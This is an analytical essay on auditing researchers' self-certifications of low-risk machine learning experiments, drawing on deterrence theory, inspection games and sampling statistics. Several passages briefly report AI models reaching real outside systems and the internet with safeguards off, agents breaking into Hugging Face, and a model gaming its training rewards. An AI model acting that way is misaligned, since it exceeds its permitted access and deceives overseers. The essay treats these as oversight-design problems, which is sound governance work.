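# Retrospective sampling audits of self-certified machine learning experiments

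## Self-certified experiments and the audits that check them later

AI laboratories have to decide which experiments need review before they start. One arrangement sorts experiments into tiers by risk. In the higher-risk tiers, a safety or security team must approve the work first. In the lowest-risk tier, the researcher files a *self-certification*, a recorded statement that the experiment falls in a class that needs no prior review, and starts at once, before anyone has checked the statement. After the experiment has started or ended, a *retrospective audit* independently checks whether the certification was correct. Auditors rarely have time to check every experiment, so they take a sample.

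How well sampling keeps such statements truthful is mostly an open question. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose the nearest published design in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Independent auditors would pick pieces of research inside AI laboratories and question the people responsible, to find out whether they understand what they or their AI tools have built. These audits check understanding rather than the truth of a form, but much of the procedure carries over. Bodkin et al. acknowledge that the design has not yet been used in practice.

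### Experiments, and why reviewing each one is slow

A machine learning experiment is a computation that researchers run to learn something about a model or a method. In a training run, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance on a task. In an evaluation, researchers score a model's answers to a set of problems without changing the model. Researchers also experiment with training environments, which are the tasks, tools and scoring code used in reinforcement learning, or training by reward. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt by the research organisation Epoch AI to list the tasks that make up AI research, divides the research cycle into six phases and places training, reinforcement-learning and evaluation runs in the same phase.

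There are many of these runs, and the number is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at the company was higher in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs for a researcher) probably account for some of the increase, though OpenAI notes that its computing capacity also grew.

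The number of reviewers does not grow as fast as the number of experiments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company, which develops the Claude models, was producing reinforcement-learning environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to adjudicate each flag, and people could not keep up with the flaws. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems. OpenAI also paused its riskier workloads after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, in July, and then examined them individually to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards came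 at "great cost and delays to frontier research". A routine review of a modest experiment would surely go faster than these emergency measures, but it would still be limited by the availability of qualified reviewers.

Controls of this kind also change what researchers work on. On August 7, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run Astra, a model that it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other model classes rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. This shift was not improper, but it suggests that researchers strongly prefer work that can start now over work that has to wait. Where researchers classify their own experiments, the same preference could lead them to change an experiment's label without changing the experiment.

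### The certification and its record

A useful certification states facts that evidence can contradict, rather than an opinion such as "I consider this experiment low-risk," which an auditor can only disagree with. The measures developers took in 2026 are a fair guide to which facts matter. OpenAI paused runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, and it set its strictest requirements for workloads that involve Astra or cyber capabilities. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Claude models got into real computer systems while running with their cyber safeguards intentionally off. The form should also list any data about dangerous capabilities, such as attack code or work on pathogens, since a model may learn from it.

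| The researcher states | An auditor can compare this with |
|---|---|
| which model the experiment uses, and its capability class | the model identifier in the job configuration |
| whether the model can execute code or call tools | tool settings and the log of calls |
| whether anything in the run can reach the internet | firewall rules and the log of outbound connections |
| whether any safeguard is off or weakened | the settings under which the model ran |
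| whether the data concern dangerous capabilities | the list of datasets, and samples from them |

A researcher wants to know whether a small model learns arithmetic faster from reordered examples. To self-certify the experiment, she names the model, answers no to every other question, and starts. A week later she repeats the test with the laboratory's newest model and gives it access to a command line. This changes two of her answers, so the experiment probably belongs in a heavier tier.

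The record should include the researcher's name, the time, her answers, the version of the rules then in force and a copy of the configuration that she cannot edit afterwards. It must also be kept long enough for an audit to use it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented but plausible example of an audit finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule had purged key log data before anyone investigated. The use of AI agents also raises the question of who signs. Bodkin and colleagues hold that whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI performed. Applied to certifications, that rule means a researcher signs for runs that her agents configured, even though she may never have read the configuration.

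### The audit, step by step

An audit begins with a *sampling frame*, the list of experiments from which the auditor draws, so an experiment missing from the list cannot be selected. Gomez and colleagues describe the equivalent in corporate auditing, the "audit universe", as an inventory of every unit that auditors could examine. A list of every job that ran on the laboratory's computers is a better frame than the more obvious choice, the certification forms, because the forms leave out any experiment for which nobody filed one. Bodkin and colleagues concede that covert research can escape audits, but argue that frontier research needs so much computing power that existing governance would detect it. That seems right for large training runs but is less reassuring for the lightest tier, where many experiments are small.

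The *selection rate* is the chance that a given certification is chosen for audit. It can be the same for every certification, or auditors can use *risk-weighted selection*, which gives a higher rate to certifications where they think error or harm is more likely. A *random floor* is a minimum selection rate for every certification, whatever its risk score. The comprehension-audit proposal mixes random draws with cases that look suspicious. It has a rule worth copying, which lets auditors drop a case they chose as suspicious if they explain why in writing, but requires them to audit every case drawn at random. Otherwise they would drop the random cases that looked uninteresting, and the sample would no longer be random.

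The auditor then compares the certification with the configuration and the logs. Both are needed because the configuration records what the researcher asked for, while the logs record what happened. Gomez and colleagues note that auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works in practice. With little evidence, auditors can offer only "limited assurance", a weaker statement than the "reasonable assurance" of a full audit.

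*Audit sensitivity* is the chance that an audit recognises a misclassification it examines. There is good reason to put it below 100%, because Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correctly flagged environments as false alarms. The *detection rate*, the chance that a given misclassification is found, is the selection rate multiplied by audit sensitivity.

In a finding, the auditor states which answer was wrong and which risk class was right. A *misclassification* is a certification that puts an experiment in a lower risk class than the rules require, whether by mistake or on purpose. The *misclassification rate* is the share of all certifications that are misclassifications. Some audits will end without a verdict because the logs are gone. Bodkin and colleagues use the status "Unable to Assess" when an audit meeting does not take place, and this puts the work on hold just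 as a failed audit would. Missing logs should probably have the same effect, because otherwise experimenters could benefit from deleting them.

The researcher can appeal. In the comprehension-audit design, the people concerned see a draft and can ask for corrections, a review board rules on any remaining dispute, and restrictions stay in force during this process. Appeals matter for certifications because many disputes will be about what a rule meant, such as whether a cached copy of a website counts as internet access, and the ruling can go into the next version of the form.

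The last element is the consequence, which may range from a corrected label to losing the right to self-certify. It may also include a *lookback*, a rule that one finding opens the same person's or team's earlier certifications to audit. Bodkin and colleagues apply consequences to the work and the unit, starting with paused releases and escalating to a suspended release authorisation. They rule out disciplinary action against individuals because they want to keep technical staff from becoming scapegoats and give them less reason to cheat in the audit. This is sensible for a test of understanding but harder to accept for a signed statement of fact, because it would protect researchers who lied as well as those who made a mistake.

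### Three purposes that pull apart

In a hypothetical laboratory, 200 researchers each file 20 certifications a quarter, or 4,000 in all. Auditors examine 5% of these, which is 200, and recognise 70% of the misclassifications they examine. They therefore detect 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5% of all misclassifications, or about one in 29. These figures rest on assumptions, and nobody has measured the 70%.

These figures do show why sampling is tempting. If one examination takes half a working day (another assumption), checking all 4,000 would take 2,000 working days a quarter, or more than thirty people working full-time. Checking 200 would take fewer than two people.

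The laboratory may want those two people to deter false statements, estimate the misclassification rate, or find harmful experiments in time to repair the damage, and what they achieve depends on which of these it wants. People tend to speak of "the audit" as if it did all three at once.

Suppose that 2% of the 4,000 certifications, or 80, are wrong. A purely random audit of 200 will contain four of them on average and, at 70% sensitivity, detect 2.8. Dividing 2.8 by 70% gives back four in 200, the true 2%, so the audit estimates the error rate reasonably well, although a single quarter's count will vary around that average. It catches bad experiments very poorly, because about 77 of the 80 go unnoticed.

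Auditors can find more errors by following a risk cue. Suppose 400 of the certifications involve tool use, and 40 of the 80 errors are among them. If all 200 audits go to that group, the auditors will on average pick 20 misclassified experiments and recognise 14, five times as many as before. But treating the group's 10% error rate as the laboratory-wide rate would overstate the latter fivefold. The other 3,600 certifications also have no chance of being selected, so a researcher who works out the cue could misclassify those experiments without being audited. This is the reason to give every certification some minimum chance of random selection.

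Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of hitting at least one failure. That is enough for their main concern, a systematic loss of understanding across an organisation. Finding the individual failures takes far more audits. In the invented laboratory, a quarter of all certifications is 1,000, and if that many were wrong, 17 audits could find at most 17 of them.

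Deterrence depends on how likely researchers think detection is before they file, and on what they expect to happen if they are caught. A secret audit can therefore yield an excellent estimate without deterring anyone. If a team knows an audit is coming next week, it will be careful, so the result will be weak evidence of how the team behaves the rest of the year.

Delay also makes problems harder to repair, though it does not harm the audit's estimate and may not weaken deterrence much. If auditors draw their sample at the end of the quarter, an experiment from the first week has waited about twelve weeks. In February, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was gaming its rewards, and it returned to an earlier saved copy, losing three days of training. Had it acted twelve weeks later, there might have been a finished model to retrain and other work built on it.

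### Error, carelessness and deceit

A wrong certification can come from someone who checked and was mistaken, someone who did not check, or someone who knew it was wrong. The logs may look identical in all three cases.

The July incidents at Anthropic show how honest error arises. The evaluation environment belonged to an outside company, and the models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open. A researcher who certified "no internet access" based on that setup would have been wrong but blameless. The researcher with the arithmetic experiment is careless if she copies last week's form after switching to the newest model. She is being deceitful if she notices that using the newest model means a two-week wait for review and names the old one anyway.

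The threat of an audit mainly deters carelessness and deceit. A liar can weigh the chance of detection against the time saved, and a careless person can decide that five minutes of checking is worthwhile. Someone who has already checked and sincerely believes her answer has no reason to act differently. Accountability can still help a little by making people check more than they otherwise would. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify and relied less uncritically on automation.

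The remedy for the remaining honest errors is mostly engineering. If software can read the model's name and the network settings from the configuration, there is little reason to have the researcher type them. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intends, and these would work equally well whether or not employees knew about audits.

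If most of the 80 wrong certifications in the invented laboratory are honest mistakes, doubling the audits or stiffening the penalties will barely change the rate of wrong certifications. Managers could easily conclude that deterrence does not work, when there were few deliberate false certifications to deter.

### Harm that has already happened

An audit after the fact cannot undo what an experiment has done. Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July, but by then the models had already entered other people's systems, which even a review that detected every incident could not have prevented.

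Self-certification suits only classes of experiment in which a single error is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. If one wrongly certified run could breach such a goal, the experiment needs review beforehand or a barrier that acts while it runs, and no amount of later sampling can replace these.

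A misclassified experiment is by definition one that the rules exclude from the lightest tier, so the laboratory has to judge that tier by the worst experiment a wrong answer could let in, not only by the experiments that belong there. Technical limits can make that worst case less harmful. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default. If a researcher on such a cluster cannot lift the block herself, her run cannot reach the internet even if she falsely certifies "no internet access".

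## Deterrence theory: how likely detection has to be

A laboratory that can tolerate an occasional wrong certification still needs to know how much auditing will keep deliberate ones rare. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) takes the standard economic approach, which assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts. In 1972 Allingham and Sandmo applied the idea to tax evasion, which is close to false self-certification because a tax return is also a signed statement about facts that the signer knows and the authority mostly does not. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of research on tax evasion, starts from Allingham and Sandmo's model, in which a risk-averse taxpayer chooses under uncertainty.

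### The basic condition

Take a researcher whose experiment needs review. She can wait for it, or she can certify falsely and start now. Let g be her gain if nobody detects the false certification, F her loss if the auditors catch her, and p the detection rate, with gain and loss both measured against waiting honestly. On average a false certification brings her (1 − p)g − pF. It does not pay when this is zero or less, which is the same as

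p ≥ g / (g + F).

Suppose she saves 3 working days by skipping review, and getting caught leaves her 20 working days worse off than honesty would have. The 20 days might combine a repeated experiment, a few months without the right to self-certify and some damage to her standing. To deter her, the detection rate must be at least 3/23, or 13%. At the invented laboratory's audit sensitivity of 70%, the auditors must select 13% / 0.70, or nearly 19%, of all certifications. That means about 745 audits a quarter, which require nearly six full-time people. The 5% selection rate in the earlier example gives a detection rate of only 3.5%, so she gains an average of 2.2 working days from each false certification.

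The required detection rate depends on what the "20 days" include. In Becker's formula the offender keeps the gain even after conviction, so the threshold for someone indifferent to risk is the gain divided by the penalty. If the 20 days are a penalty on top of 3 days that the researcher has already saved and will keep, the required detection rate is 3/20, or 15%, and the selection rate is about 21%. A laboratory can take the 3 days back by refusing to let her use the results until after a review.

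To deter her with 5% selection, the laboratory would have to raise the loss to about 83 working days, which is more than a quarter's work, or shorten the wait. If review took one day instead of three, the threshold would fall to 1/21, and selecting about 7% of certifications would be enough. If review took less than about six hours, selecting 5% would be enough. Quick reviews are hard to provide when reviewers are scarce, but they reduce the temptation for everyone without punishing anyone. A researcher who faces a two-week wait gains 10 working days, and deterring her takes a detection rate of 33% and a selection rate of 48%. A single selection rate for the whole laboratory will therefore deter some false certifications and not others.

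*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses nearly the same condition for AI agents that attach checkable claims to their proposals, but also accounts for the work of preparing a true or a false report. The printed inequality has a sign error. It makes extra work on a false report raise the detection rate needed, but under the paper's own payoffs that work should lower it. With the sign corrected, if faking a certification takes half a day more than being honest, because the researcher has to disguise the configuration, the threshold drops from 13% to 2.5/23, or 11%. If being honest takes half a day more, because the application for review is long, the threshold rises to 15%.

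Becker also pointed out that if offenders care only about the average result, the authorities can cut the chance of detection, raise the penalty in proportion, and keep the same deterrence for less money. The cheapest policy is then a very small chance of a very severe punishment. He thinks this may explain why some countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished severely but convicted rarely, though he notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. Laboratories would probably have the same problem. An auditor who knows that a finding will end a colleague's career has a strong reason to decide that the rule was ambiguous. This would lower audit sensitivity, and the laboratory would lose some of the deterrence it expected from the harsher penalty.

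### What a lookback changes

The analysis so far treats each false certification as a separate gamble. With a lookback, each additional lie increases both how much the researcher can lose and her chance of losing it.

At a detection rate of 3.5%, someone who files k false certifications escapes detection entirely with probability 0.965 to the power k. If all 20 of her certifications in a quarter are false, this probability is 49%, so the auditors catch her at least once with a probability of about 51%. If one finding then brings the 20-day loss for each false certification of that quarter, deterring her from falsifying the whole set still requires a 13% chance of detection, and the actual chance is far higher.

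| False certifications in the quarter | Chance of at least one finding | Average net gain, no lookback (days) | Average net gain, full lookback (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 10.1% | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 13.3% | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| 20 | 51.0% | 43.9 | −174 |

Without a lookback, 5% selection does not deter a researcher who calculates in this way, and the best plan is to falsify every certification. With a lookback, habitual falsification is no longer worthwhile, but a researcher still gains from one to three false certifications a quarter, and gains most from two. If all 200 researchers in the laboratory reasoned like this, they would file 400 false certifications a quarter, 10% of the total.

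The window could also be longer. If a finding led auditors to review a full year of certifications, a researcher who falsified two every quarter would have eight at risk and about a 25% chance of a finding, so her plan would no longer be worthwhile. She would have to limit herself to two or three a year. A window this long only works if the laboratory keeps its configurations and logs for a year.

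The calculation makes two assumptions that favour the lookback. The first is that auditors recognise every false certification once they know whom to suspect. If they still recognise only 70% of the researcher's other false certifications, the break-even point rises from four false certifications to about six. The second is that audits succeed or fail independently. If the 30% that auditors miss all depend on one trick that leaves no trace in the logs, a researcher who uses that trick 20 times is no more likely to get caught than one who uses it once.

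The penalty also has a practical limit, since 20 losses of 20 days add up to 400 working days, more than anyone works in a year. A total loss of about 58 days would be enough to make 20 false certifications unprofitable, though some smaller numbers of them would remain slightly profitable. A lookback also gives anyone with a bad record a reason to hide it, which is one argument for reducing the penalty when people report their own errors.

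### The inspection game

The analysis so far treats the selection rate as fixed, but auditors and their managers also respond to incentives. If they believe everyone is honest, auditing looks like a waste of time. Game theorists model this problem as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party who may be tempted to break a rule. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field grew out of the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and now includes applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

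In the basic inspection game, the auditor wants to check only if the researcher is lying, and the researcher wants to lie only if the auditor won't check. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor always checks, the researcher is honest, and the auditor would rather save the effort. Once the auditor stops checking, the researcher starts to lie, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is mixed. Each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options.

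Suppose that an audit takes half a working day and that catching a false certification saves the laboratory 12 days of later repair. Both figures are invented, like the others here. If a share q of certifications is false, one more audit saves q × 0.70 × 12 days on average, which equals the half day it takes when q is about 6%. In equilibrium, then, about 6% of certifications are false and the auditors examine nearly 19% of all certifications, the rate worked out above at which the researcher is indifferent.

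If the researcher's loss doubles from 20 days to 40, her threshold falls to 3/43, and a selection rate of 10% leaves her indifferent. The auditors are still indifferent only when 6% of certifications are false. The higher penalty therefore nearly halves the number of inspections but does not change the share of certifications that are false. Each researcher would be more reluctant to lie if the selection rate stayed the same, but auditors who see less lying have less reason to inspect, so the rate falls. Reducing false certifications in this game requires changing the auditors' own incentives. If software cut the average audit to a quarter of a day, for example, the equilibrium share would fall from 6% to 3%.

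Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same pattern for two AI models in training, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to check the answers. In their formulas, the penalty for a bad answer affects only how often the second model checks. They add that the two models generally do not settle into the mixed equilibrium. If people behave similarly, a laboratory might cycle from a scandal to a burst of audits, a clean quarter, budget cuts and another scandal. As a remedy, Agarwal and colleagues propose a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards of both models. They report that it cut false answers on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%. This would be hard to do with employees, who would notice their penalties changing every week.

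The paradox may be weak in the short run, because salaried auditors do not weigh up each audit like this. But someone sets their budget, and after two quarters with no findings, that person will probably question the need for two full-time auditors.

### Committing to a rate in advance

The paradox disappears if the laboratory fixes its selection rate first, announces it, and keeps to it whatever the auditors find. If the rate is 20%, a researcher who could save 3 days by lying expects to lose more than that, so she tells the truth. The auditors then find only honest mistakes and would like to stop, but they can no longer make that decision. A higher penalty also becomes useful again. With a 40-day loss, the laboratory can commit to a rate just above 10% and still get truthful certifications.

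Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) consider an inspector who tells the other party what the inspection procedure is. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the other party will then comply, even where false alarms are possible.

The commitment has to last to the end of the period, though. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, while the other party keeps count of them. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other party acts legally as long as inspections remain. Once the inspections run out, that party can violate freely.

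In von Stengel's model, for example, an inspector with one inspection left and n weeks to go inspects this week with probability 1/(n + b), where b is the penalty as a multiple of the gain. With the numbers used here, b is 20/3, so the probability is about 5% in the first week of a 13-week quarter and about 12% with two weeks left. If the inspection is still unused in the last week, the inspector uses it then. But there is a 61% chance that the inspection happens earlier, after which the team knows it is safe until the next quarter.

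If a laboratory promised each team one surprise audit per quarter, a team that had just been audited would know it was safe until the next quarter. The laboratory would do better to select certifications for audit at random, drawing independently for each one when it is filed. The number of audits will then vary from week to week, which complicates staffing, but an audit yesterday will not change a researcher's chance of another today.

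The laboratory also needs mechanisms that hold it to its audit rate. A program that no manager can overrule could draw the cases, and the laboratory could publish the rate and the number of completed audits so that researchers would notice a cut. The comprehension-audit proposal requires auditors to examine every randomly drawn case, which helps because the rate would otherwise fall as auditors chose to skip individual cases.

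A laboratory that commits to an audit policy will sometimes audit more than it needs to. *Commitment versus Flexibility* illustrates this with an agency that polices pollution. A strict, uniform policy deters polluters but involves excessive enforcement. The agency could instead adjust each investigation to the severity of the spill, but then potential polluters will anticipate its response. For self-certification, it seems reasonable to set a minimum rate of random audits that nobody can lower, and to select further audits by risk. Only the guaranteed random audits avoid the paradox, so the others should not count towards the 13%.

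### When the laboratory cannot raise the penalty

A laboratory can withdraw privileges or dismiss someone, but it may not want to lose a skilled researcher over one form. Suppose the largest loss it will impose is equivalent to 5 working days. The threshold is then 3/8, and the selection rate has to be 54%, or more than 2,100 audits a quarter. In theory, then, a modest audit programme with modest penalties seems unlikely to be an effective deterrent.

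Environmental regulators have faced a similar problem, apparently with better results than the theory predicts. *Regulatory dealing* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes, and that violators it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of compliance. Firms nevertheless comply a significant portion of the time.

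In 1988 Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which a regulator sorts firms into two groups, inspecting one lightly and the other more often, with more severe penalties. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the heavy group, and it can move back if a later inspection finds that it complies. A firm in the heavy group therefore has a reason to comply beyond avoiding a fine.

The same scheme could work for researchers. Let W be the value, in working days, of returning to the light group. In the heavy group, a researcher whom the auditors catch loses F and also loses the return that a clean audit would have brought. The condition becomes

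p ≥ g / (g + F + W).

With a capped loss of 5 days and a W of 10, the threshold is 3/18, so a selection rate of 24% is enough, rather than 54%. If 20 of the 200 researchers are in the heavy group and the auditors select 5% of everyone else's certifications, the whole programme requires about 275 audits a quarter.

Despite this saving, violating in the light group remains almost as tempting as before. At a detection rate of 3.5%, the fear of a transfer deters a researcher there only if the transfer and the penalty together are worth about 83 days. In Harrington's model, a firm can find it best to violate in the light group and comply in the heavy one, so the threat works partly because the regulator tolerates some violations. In a laboratory, W can come from convenience instead, because people in the light group start their experiments at once and people in the heavy group might have to file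 more evidence with each certification. Even an honest researcher would then check her forms more carefully to stay in the light group.

The theory is also less well supported than it looks. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and shows that the results may not hold otherwise. Researchers are not identical, since one may save an afternoon by lying and another may save two weeks. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had participants move between two inspection groups and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. They explain the difference by bounded rationality, meaning that people respond to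 the incentives but make mistakes about the best choice. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation for the original puzzle, in which the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. The 24% is therefore only a rough guide to how much auditing the heavy group needs, though none of this makes a two-group scheme a bad idea.

### Do researchers calculate like this?

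The condition g/(g + F) assumes that researchers know the detection rate, that they care only about the average result, and that they choose whether to lie. All three assumptions are doubtful, and relaxing them changes the required rate a lot.

Deterrence depends on the detection rate that researchers believe in. They can learn the selection rate from their own audits and from colleagues. At 5%, someone who files 20 certifications a quarter will have one audit a quarter on average. Audit sensitivity is harder to learn. An honest researcher learns nothing about what auditors miss by passing an audit, but one who lied learns that her method works. A detection rate that deters people at first may therefore deter persistent liars less over time.

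The detection rate needed for deterrence depends on how the researcher weighs the loss. If she dreads a 20-day loss as though it were 40 days, a detection rate of 7% is enough, with a selection rate of 10%. If she is facing a deadline and gives a loss next quarter only half its weight, the laboratory needs a detection rate of 23% and must select about a third of all certifications. Becker reports that two studies of seven felonies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, usually found a larger effect from the probability of punishment than from its size. In his theory, this pattern means that offenders like risk. If researchers are similar, a laboratory should put its effort into detection rather than harsher penalties. But burglary is very different from a false statement on a form about network access, and a preference for risk is not the only possible explanation for the pattern. Someone who thinks little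 about the future would also pay less attention to the size of a distant penalty.

A low detection rate can also discourage researchers from checking their forms for mistakes. Suppose that a check takes five minutes, and that without it there is a 2% chance that the form puts the experiment in too low a class. If the laboratory punishes carelessness as severely as lying, a researcher who skips the check at 5% selection loses an average of about 7 minutes to penalties. But if she checks and finds a mistake, she has to wait three days for review. With a 2% chance of a mistake, the average delay is nearly half an hour, so a researcher who weighs only these losses would not check. Below a detection rate of 13%, the incentives that favor lying also favor staying ignorant, and ignorance is much easier to excuse. The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger if the laboratory punishes carelessness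 less than lying, as seems fair. This is another reason to have software fill in the facts wherever it can.

AI agents may soon fill in many of these forms, and they might fit the theory better than people do. Bańka and Chudziak tested their scheme with two agents running on GPT-4.1, a "Trader" that proposed deals and a "Risk Manager" that approved them after random checks. The rate of bad approvals stayed low across audit intensities and under stronger incentives to mislead. The Risk Manager also rejected borderline proposals that lacked checkable claims, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of an audit contributed to the low rate.

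The most serious objection is that most people would comply without the threat. If the condition described everyone, at 5% selection and without a lookback every researcher would falsify every certification whenever review took three days, which nobody believes. *Regulatory dealing* records substantial compliance by firms that have little to fear. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on the theory of inspections, acknowledges that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. *An Evasive Topic* discusses how economists have had to extend their models of tax evasion to explain why some people do not evade at all. People may comply because they dislike lying, believe in the rule, or care what their colleagues think of them.

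If a researcher's aversion to lying is equivalent to losing m days, the threshold becomes (g − m)/(g + F). When lying would save three days, a researcher whose m is 3 or more needs no audit to stay honest, and one whose m is 2 needs a detection rate of only 4%. The objection is therefore correct about most people, and 13% probably overstates what a typical researcher requires. But m does not grow with the wait. For a researcher who stands to lose two weeks before a deadline, an aversion to lying worth 3 days still leaves a threshold of 7/30, or 23%.

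Audits mainly deter the minority whose scruples are weak or whose temptation is unusually strong. Suppose that 180 of the 200 researchers would never lie, and that the other 20 lie whenever the arithmetic above favors it. Without a lookback, those 20 can falsify everything they file, up to 400 certifications a quarter, which would make 10% of the laboratory's certifications false. With a quarterly lookback and the same 200 audits, their best plan is to file two false certifications each, or 40 in all. The 180 honest researchers also see colleagues start every experiment three days earlier, and some of them may not stay honest for long if nobody ever checks. Only experiments can show how much of this happens when people face a real threat of audit.

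## Sampling theory: what an audited sample can prove

Suppose the auditors in the hypothetical laboratory check 200 of the quarter's 4,000 certifications and find nothing wrong. They may have missed errors in those 200, and they have not looked at the other 3,800. What the laboratory can conclude depends on how many certifications the auditors examined, how they chose them, and how often they recognise a misclassification.

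### The chance of finding at least one

Let q be the misclassification rate and d the audit sensitivity. A randomly chosen audit finds a misclassification with probability qd, because the certification has to be wrong and the auditor has to notice. If n audits are independent, all of them find nothing with probability (1 − qd)^n, so the chance of at least one finding is

1 − (1 − qd)^n.

US food inspectors use the same formula without the d. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service's table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives 300 samples for a 95% chance of catching at least one violation when 1% of the population is in violation. In general, the required sample size is n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − qd), where p is the desired chance, q is the fraction in violation, and d is the chance that an auditor recognises a violation. If auditors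 recognise only 70% of errors, the 300 becomes about 430.

The formula assumes that each certification is drawn from the full list, but auditors don't examine the same certification twice. If D certifications on a list of N are wrong, the exact chance that a random sample of n includes none of them is C(N − D, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) uses this version to plan searches for contaminated surfaces, and its *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling* notes that it works for any finite population. The exact formula assumes that inspectors never make a mistake. If they can miss errors, the chance of finding none is the sum, over every k, of the chance that the sample includes exactly k wrong certifications multiplied by (1 − d)^k, the chance that inspectors miss all k.

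The exact formula matters most when the list of certifications is short. Suppose a team files 100 certifications, two of them wrong, and auditors who never miss an error examine 50. The exact chance of finding at least one wrong certification is 75%, while the simpler formula gives 64%. For the whole laboratory, the two formulas nearly agree. The table uses the exact formula with 70% sensitivity.

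| Wrong certifications among 4,000 | Chance that 200 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 94% | about 210 |
| 40 | 76% | about 410 |
| 20 | 51% | about 800 |
| 4 | 13% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 3.5% | impossible |

So if 2% of the 4,000 certifications are misclassified, 200 audits will probably reveal a problem but will find only about three of the 80 errors. Such audits are a poor way to look for rare errors. In the last row, where only one certification is wrong, even auditing all 4,000 gives only a 70% chance of finding it, because the auditors may examine it and pass it.

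### When every audit comes back clean

A clean sample puts an upper limit on the misclassification rate, q, because a high rate would make a clean result implausible. If auditors make no errors, n audits all come back clean with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the upper limit on q is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

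After 200 clean audits, the 95% upper limit on the misclassification rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. At 70% sensitivity, 200 audits provide only as much evidence as 140 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 3/140, or about 2.1%. A clean quarter is therefore still compatible with about 86 misclassified experiments among the 4,000. This figure is an upper limit rather than a likely count. If 86 or more experiments were misclassified, a sample this clean would turn up in no more than about one quarter in twenty.

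The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains it to surgeons who claim zero deaths or complications in their series of operations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. An audit with low sensitivity has the same problem as a surgeon who never calls patients after they go home and so can miss later complications.

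The usual textbook interval fails when the audited sample contains no errors. It takes the observed error rate and adds a margin based on the variation in the sample, but a sample with no errors has no variation. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, according to a report published by the National Academies. After 200 audits with no errors, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the unaudited experiments have no errors either.

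A few findings also leave the true rate uncertain. Suppose the auditors find three misclassifications, about the number expected at a true rate of 2%. The exact 90% interval, corrected for sensitivity, is about 0.6% to 5.5%, or about 23 to 220 wrong certifications. Eleven findings in 800 audits over a year would narrow it to between 1.1% and 3.3%. A quarter-to-quarter improvement that a laboratory credits to a new training course will be mostly noise.

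Small groups have even wider limits. A random sample of 200 will include about 20 of the 400 certifications that involve tool use. If all 20 are clean, the exact upper limit is 14%, or 20% after correction for sensitivity, so as many as 80 of the 400 could be wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule of three to subgroups such as patients of one age or sex. It also warns that the rule can make an unobserved event look more frequent than it is.

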